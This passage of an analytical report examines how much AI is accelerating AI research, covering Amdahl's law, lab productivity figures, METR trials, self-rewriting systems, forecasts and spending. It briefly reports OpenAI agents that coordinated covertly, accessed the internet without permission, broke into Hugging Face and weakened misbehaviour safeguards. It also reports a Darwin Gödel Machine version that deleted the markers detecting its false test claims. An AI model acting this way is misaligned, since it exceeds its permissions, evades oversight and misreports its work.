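Even the lower ceiling saves about 35 years on the harder problems. But this assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing, because extra labour can't raise effort once effort reaches the ceiling. If effort stayed at six times today's level, a problem of difficulty 10,000 would take about 1,700 years. For now, compute is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

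A minimum time for each round of self-improvement causes a different kind of delay. Suppose protecting humanity requires AI a million times as capable as today's on some measure, and each round doubles capability. Reaching that level would take about 20 rounds, which is under two years if a round lasts a month, five years if it lasts three months, and 20 years if it lasts a year. At an annual catastrophe risk *h* of 1%, the chance of catastrophe during that time is about 2%, 5% or 18%. A plateau below the necessary level would be worse than any of these delays, since more rounds would not help.

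A slower loop also gives people longer to make AI safe, but that might still not be long enough. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace. Safety researchers and governments would have one year to deal with it.

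## What AI already contributes to AI research

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. But writing code is only one part of research, and speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job less than people tend to expect.

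Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of those hours of work ten times faster. The 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 hours. It goes about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the speed of the whole is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
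|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The 20 hours of work done without AI rose from a fifth of the original project to 71% of the shorter one. Anthropic has already run into this effect, as human review has become a bottleneck now that its staff produce code faster than people can review it.

The table gives shares of working time, which can be very different from shares of code. If coding takes up 30% of researchers' time and AI makes 80% of that coding ten times faster, AI has sped up only 24% of the work, and the work as a whole goes about 1.3 times as fast.

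Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed mix of work, but people do more of whatever has become easier. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so counting it as four years saved would be a mistake.

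### Anthropic's figures

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. In March 2026, the company polled 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. Cunningham and colleagues used this figure when calculating how strong the loop is.

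Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower. METR (2026) thought a similar staff survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

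A more direct measure is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's count, in which this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Even if that 26% were a share of working time and now took no time at all, the overall speed-up would be only 1.35 times, by Amdahl's law. Any further gain has to come from help with the other 74%.

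Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds in its engineers' working sessions. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeed. Engineers also choose which problems to give Claude, so the rate could rise without any improvement in Claude if they learn to avoid the kind it gets wrong.

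### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That month, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal. By mid-August, its agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own) were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, they had run for less total time than humans had worked.

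Running time measures input, and an agent can run all night without finding anything. Experiments per researcher were also at a record high in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had grown too, so the increase can't all be attributed to the agents. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. In the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

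OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives figures for how often agents finish tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. Task lengths in hours refer to the time the task would take a person.

| Task | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | March | 23% |
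| Two to four hours | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | August to October | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which problems they give to agents, so the rise in success rate may not be due only to better AI. This change could lower the rate if researchers trust their agents more and give them harder problems, or raise it if they learn the agents' weaknesses and choose more suitable ones.

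How much time these success rates save depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and that handing it to an agent costs half an hour of explaining and checking whether or not the agent succeeds. If the researcher redoes every failed task, the average time per task at a 23% success rate is

0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours,

which is hardly worth the trouble. At 46% the average falls to 2.1 hours, so work goes 1.4 times as fast, and at 79% it goes 2.7 times as fast. In this example, doubling the success rate from March to October turns a gain of 7% into one of about 40%. The real gain is probably larger, because a researcher can often rescue a failing attempt with a hint, and can do something else while the agent works.

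OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If a team with agents can do the same work with 60% of its people, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. That is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But the question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to say they would give up their colleagues.

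Agents can also set research back. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to be taking separate security tests. Instead, they contacted one another through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. It paused one stage of training for its latest models for two weeks, and some of the controls it then added slowed ordinary research. In October, OpenAI reported that two coding agents had weakened the safeguards meant to flag AI misbehaviour. None of the productivity figures accounts for setbacks like these.

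### METR's trials and estimates

Randomized trials are the most rigorous way to measure the benefit of AI. METR ran one in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to shorten them by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

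This result is the main reason to distrust staff surveys. It is weak evidence about the AI of late 2026, because the programmers used tools from early 2025, and people who know a large project well have the least to gain from an assistant that doesn't.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the saving was about 4%, and the interval again included zero. Finding people willing to work without AI for a comparison gets harder as AI becomes more useful. Some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without it, and others withheld the tasks where they thought it would help most. The trial therefore missed many of the cases with the largest gains, and METR decided to redesign it.

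METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, tracks the length of tasks AI models can complete rather than human productivity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, which bases task length on how long people with relevant expertise took to do the same tasks. At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that.

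A 50% success rate is low for work that has to go right at every step. If a project consists of five tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, and nobody corrects failures, the chance of finishing it is about 3%. Human checking therefore matters much more in a long project than the time horizon alone suggests.

The measure has also been running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version of the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

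### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR's most ambitious attempt to measure how much AI speeds up AI research overall is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and compute, shared test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

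*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from these figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8). With METR's lowest and highest figures, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.4. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

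Much of the public evidence concerns how fast Anthropic's models gain points on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models make it much harder to believe that Mythos Preview was a single jump, with the same pace of progress before and after it. One could still argue this from the public models alone.

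Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, but much of the missing evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The 80% figure is the least certain, because Anthropic's compute was growing during the same period and there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare it with.

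Still, the estimate fits reasonably well with what the staff reported. Ho and Whitfill put labour at about a third of the input to AI research and compute at the rest. Making the staff four times as productive would speed up research by a factor of the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. A fourfold gain for each person and a 1.7-fold gain for the company could both be roughly right, although the numbers are so rough that the match may be luck. The same calculation with OpenAI's headcount answer gives only about 1.2.

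The loop can sustain itself only if each further improvement adds enough, and a speed-up of 1.7 doesn't show that it does. In September, Cunningham and colleagues thought each improvement still added too little.

### Carrying out research and choosing it

AI is much better at carrying out a research plan than at deciding which plan is worth pursuing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance by itself and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute.

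The agents came up with every experiment themselves, something Eurisko's successors could not do for decades. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. A team that is very good at raising a score will find whatever raises it, including tricks that work only in the small models it practises on.

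Anthropic tried to test judgement more directly, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

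In all of these cases, the researcher's choice had left room for improvement. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. Together, these results imply that Mythos Preview would beat Anthropic's researchers more than half the time only if over two-thirds of their decisions were of the weaker kind. The researchers are presumably better than that. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is probably more informative than either figure.

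METR's November update also tested judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers have improved AI at coding and mathematics largely by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good one. GPT-6 still failed some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff had solved in hours or days.

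Anthropic replies that good judgement matters less than people think, because ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a few people with good judgement could direct an enormous amount of AI labour. Hanson would agree that progress comes largely from thousands of small insights. But somebody has to decide which small ideas deserve a large training run, and when compute is scarce, a bad choice takes it away from better ideas. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue.

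### Systems that rewrite themselves

A few experiments come closer to the original picture of seed AI because they use a program that changes programs and keeps the changes that work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses Gemini models to suggest edits to code, runs and scores each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth.

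AlphaEvolve also made a heavily used calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. Amdahl's law applies again here, because the calculation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time to begin with. An AI had sped up the training of its own successors, but doubling the speed of training would take 70 rounds that each gained another 1%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described in 2025, edits its own code. It starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, has it rewrite its own harness, and tests the result on programming problems. It keeps poor versions in the archive as long as they still work, because they sometimes lead to good ones later.

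After 80 rounds, the best agent fixed 50% of the bugs in SWE-bench, a standard test, up from 20%. On a second test, with problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents had added better editing tools and had learned to try several solutions and compare them. The system then performed about as well as the best open-source agents designed by people. It is hard to tell from 80 rounds whether it would have improved much further, but the language model inside it never changed, so there was presumably a limit to how much improving the code around it could help.

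The Darwin Gödel Machine also exploited flaws in its scoring, as Eurisko had. When researchers asked it to stop its agents from claiming to have run tests they hadn't run, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect these false claims.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November, offer a useful way to sort such systems. They write one round of improvement as

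*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ, Φₖ),

where *X*ₖ is the thing being improved in round *k*, Φₖ is the feedback on how well it works, and *I*ₖ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. *X* can be a single answer, a model, a harness or even the set of practice tasks. If *I* stays the same in every round, the system is only improving a component, however many rounds it runs. Recursive self-improvement requires *I* to get better too, and Liu and colleagues stress that a series of better and better agents doesn't prove that this has happened.

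By this standard, AlphaEvolve mostly improves components. A faster calculation makes the next Gemini cheaper to train, but no better at suggesting edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves part of the improver, because the agent that gets rewritten also does the next rewriting, but the rules for choosing and testing agents stay as people wrote them. Zhang and her colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. It still made progress but ended with a lower score, which suggests that the later agents were better improvers.

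That result depends partly on the choice of task, because rewriting a coding agent is itself a coding job. An agent that got better at writing poetry would be no better at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 follow-up by Zhang and others, addresses this by letting agents also edit the procedure for making improvements. The system gave itself a memory that lasted between rounds and ways to track its own performance, and these also helped on kinds of task it had not developed them for.

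The way to test an improver is to compare how far the old one and the new one get from the same starting point. Anthropic does something like this with every model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still giving correct results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

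Anthropic warns that the speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training should not be expected to speed up as much. The comparison between models is more meaningful, and it shows no levelling off so far. But the test measures how well each new model improves code, and doesn't show who made the model better. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's staff were still largely responsible for that progress, with a growing supply of chips.

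## What researchers and forecasters expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

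Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research by steadily improving current methods. Academics were more divided, and several thought automation would take a conceptual breakthrough. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and thought it could be done largely by searching through possible settings for a model. A PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance.

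Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI would produce plenty of ideas but struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. One company researcher expected a threshold when a model can judge its own answers, because the self-improvement loop would no longer have to wait for people.

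The split between companies and universities is hard to interpret. Company researchers had watched several rounds of progress from the inside, and their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics said their culture rewards criticism, and one warned that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But people who believe in AI self-improvement tend to join AI companies, and those companies have reason to impress investors. These factors could produce the same split even if both groups had the same evidence.

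Twenty of the 25 interviewees were worried, but that doesn't mean 80% of AI researchers are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 through papers on self-improvement or AI-assisted research, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. They also defined an intelligence explosion as a loop "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities" that eventually needs no people. AI progress can be exponential without its growth rate rising, so interviewees who accepted the idea may have pictured quite different futures.

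### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed much larger groups since 2016. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, it asked some of them how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. It received 299 answers.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of answers |
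|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

The average answer was about 44%, using the midpoint of each band. Researchers therefore took the possibility of an explosion seriously, though nearly half thought it unlikely. The question assumed that AI was already doing nearly all the research, so the answers don't show when AI would reach that point.

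The most recent survey round was in late 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". They answered before nearly all the evidence of AI speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI appeared.

Earlier surveys show how quickly expert opinion can change. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 2012–13 survey in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, used a stricter definition and put the date at 2061. The date had hardly moved six years later, when *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) reported 2059. In the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, it moved forward to 2047.

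The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than a new generation of AI does. The 2047 date is for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The same survey also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the answer was 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap seems to come mostly from the way people think about tasks and jobs. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey asks about the same topic in several ways as a check.

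A report can also misdescribe what a survey question measured. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its panel gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would describe progress as rapid at the end of 2030. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should have answered 25%. The institute later corrected its wording.

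### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known dated forecast, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of this happening, were later. A median can fall after the most likely year because long delays are possible, while arrival decades before that year is not. According to AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's dates had roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

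The group's dates then moved back and forth. At first, the group mainly tracked the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, as reported in AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

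In August, the AI Futures Project added a simple model based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Let *u* be the speed-up, so that *u* − 1 is the part due to AI. If *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the time until the speed-up reaches a target *u*\* is

*d* × log₂((*u*\* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target speed-up of 20. On these guesses, the target would be reached in 21 months, or about May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, roughly the lowest value he considered plausible, reaching the target would take 44 months. If the present speed-up were 2 and the doubling time were 3.6 months, as he derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, it would take 15 months.

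Two other methods, based on METR's time horizon and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. The group acknowledged that it might have favoured numbers that confirmed its existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before choosing his numbers.

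Three months later, METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic overturned the forecast. The estimate implied that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, the chance of that much speedup by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues switched to a harder milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is reached when a company would rather have only these AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of this before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

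| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in AI's research judgement continues at the same rate | July or September 2027 |
| Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings a growing speed-up | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do keeps rising | Late 2027 |
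| Staff's own estimates of their productivity keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. At a background risk *h* of 1% a year, humanity has about a 1% chance of catastrophe before the end of 2027, compared with 18% before 2047, the date from the 2023 survey. If the new forecast is right, there is little time left for another catastrophe to happen first, and almost all the remaining risk comes from the transition to such AI.

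Most of these methods draw on the same information from one company, so they could all be wrong together. The February date also depends on METR's estimate being right. If METR would report such a high figure half the time when it was true and one time in twenty when it was false, someone who initially thought such a speed-up 4% likely should now think it only about 29% likely. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their August model had been wrong, though they couldn't establish why. On the other hand, at least three of the methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late.

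All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Since August, the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Researchers may not want that speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

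Forecasters outside the group have revised their views too. Mowshowitz reported in November that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, but that many people remained sceptical.

### How large an explosion

People who agree on when AI will automate research can still disagree about what follows. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought gave about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would fit into less than one. Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Cambridge paper in which 22 scholars, including Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, warned that a year of progress might take only five weeks. That is also roughly a tenfold speed-up, the same as in the 2023 survey question.

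Forethought's 20% is lower than the survey average of 44%, but it covers a narrower outcome. Davidson and Houlden estimated the chance that software improvements alone would compress ten years of AI progress into one. The survey question allowed five years for a speed-up to develop and covered technology in general. The two figures might therefore reflect similar views of how strong the loop will be.

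### OpenAI's target

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman has said that the company may miss this goal, according to The Gentle Light, a news-summary website. An ambitious date can attract investors and staff even if the people who set it privately expect to be late.

Commercial interest doesn't explain every such claim, however. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", but they were asking for the means to slow that work down.

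### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2000, Yudkowsky estimated that AI would arrive in about 2020 without a special push. That was at least six years too early, since AI companies still need people to build each new model. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, he will have been off by about seven years, which is respectable for a forecast made two decades ahead. Some of that accuracy was probably luck, because he expected a carefully designed program that rewrote its own code and did not foresee companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on training and running neural networks.

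Recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with predictions by researchers, company leaders, professional-standard forecasters and himself. The largest error was in mathematics. VentureBeat reported that researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. A year later, the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

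| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives in about 2020 (Yudkowsky) | 2000 | AI research still depends on people in late 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 (AI Impacts survey) | 2024 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
| The largest AI company has yearly revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | About $65 billion |
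| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18. Over this period, dismissing their claims as hype would have led to a larger error than believing them. But progress was unusually fast, and believing such claims might work badly in a slower period.

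*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, though not on revenue. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, the group put the figure at 70–90%. The group was grading its own scenario, and the result depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging them individually, instead of first grouping them by type, raised the 2025 estimate from 65% to 75%. The group also acknowledged some misses that a percentage can't capture. For example, the scenario had China merging its leading AI projects by mid-2026, and the group saw no sign of that.

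Most of the forecasts that underestimated the pace of AI progress were about test scores, which developers work hard to raise. Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected that AI would not have had a large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it hasn't.

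## What markets and governments will pay for, and for how long

Nearly every forecast of when AI will automate research assumes that somebody keeps paying for the researchers and the chips. According to the race argument, ordinary markets and governments will pay for enough work to reach seed AI in time if it is easy, but will give up before reaching it if it is very hard.

For the first claim, Yudkowsky relied on what he called Clemmensen's Law, the rule that the existing system "suffices" to bring the technology about. Under the same rule, modest changes to society would hardly alter the date, and radical ones would probably delay it because of the upheaval, however efficient the new system turned out to be. He shortened this to "Don't meddle", meaning that people who wanted seed AI should stay out of politics and social reform.

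The rule doesn't explain why the existing system would be enough. The most likely reason is that customers will pay for half-finished AI. An investor who wants a 10% yearly return values a dollar due in two years at 83 cents today, but a dollar due in 20 years at only 15 cents. A 20-year project that earns nothing until the end is therefore very hard to finance. If the same project consists of ten two-year steps, and each step produces something people will buy, no investor has to look more than two years ahead, and nobody has to want the final result or believe it will be achieved.

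Large technology companies now behave much like this. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that neither Amazon nor Google mentioned superintelligence when presenting its results for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon talked about its cloud business, which it thinks could bring in a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years.

Yudkowsky's 2000 plan to start an AI industry with a programming tool also depended on selling the early steps. His best guess was that the first stage needed about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to last three years. An industry that sells programming tools did appear, and his institute had little to do with its finances, which counts in favour of Clemmensen's Law.

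### The current boom

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) added up what five companies expected to spend in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment.

| Company | Expected capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
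| SpaceX, which includes xAI | up to $88 billion |
| Total | up to $828 billion |

The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the first four companies are spending nearly three times as much as they did two years ago. *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* (Telecompaper) reports a forecast that nine American and Chinese companies will together spend $957 billion in 2026 and about 60% more in 2027.

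Growth of 60% a year can't last long, whatever investors think of AI. Four more years of it would take the nine companies to about $6.3 trillion a year, roughly 5% of everything the world produces.

The companies are also running short of their own cash. Free cash flow is the money a business has left after paying for its operations and equipment. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together generated $62 billion in free cash flow over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, only Microsoft, of the five companies in the table, had positive free cash flow. More of their spending now has to be funded by lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds quickly. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value in one day, partly because of worries about this spending.

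Three weeks later, Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the shares were priced at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 that Anthropic first proposed. But Anthropic is unprofitable by standard accounting rules and has committed to spending $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months. Its share of the proceeds would cover less than 14 months of payments at that rate.

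OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. In December, Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown for two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

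If the four largest spenders on infrastructure keep spending $720 billion a year, after six years they would need roughly $540 billion a year just to replace what wears out, before paying for electricity or staff. This estimate assumes that all four divide their spending as Google does, with about 65% going on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. It also assumes that their data centres last 20 years. AI would not have to earn the whole $540 billion, because some of the equipment serves ordinary cloud customers, but the sum is more than ten times OpenAI's present yearly revenue.

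So the easy branch looks sound for now. Companies are paying for an enormous amount of work without any appeal to save humanity. But they are paying because they expect the next few steps to sell, and that expectation can collapse within months.

### Rival states

Governments also have a military reason to fund AI research. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong outlined how an AI arms race might differ from the nuclear one. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, three to eight years apart. If AI greatly accelerated research, even a lead of a few months could put a country many generations of technology ahead of its rivals, perhaps far enough to disarm a nuclear-armed one safely. States would then have a strong incentive to push AI research hard and to control it themselves.

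Shulman and Armstrong also expected the states that were most optimistic or careless about the dangers to take the lead. A commenter asked whether a corporate arms race deserved consideration too. So far the corporate race has been the more important one, at least by the amounts of money companies have announced.

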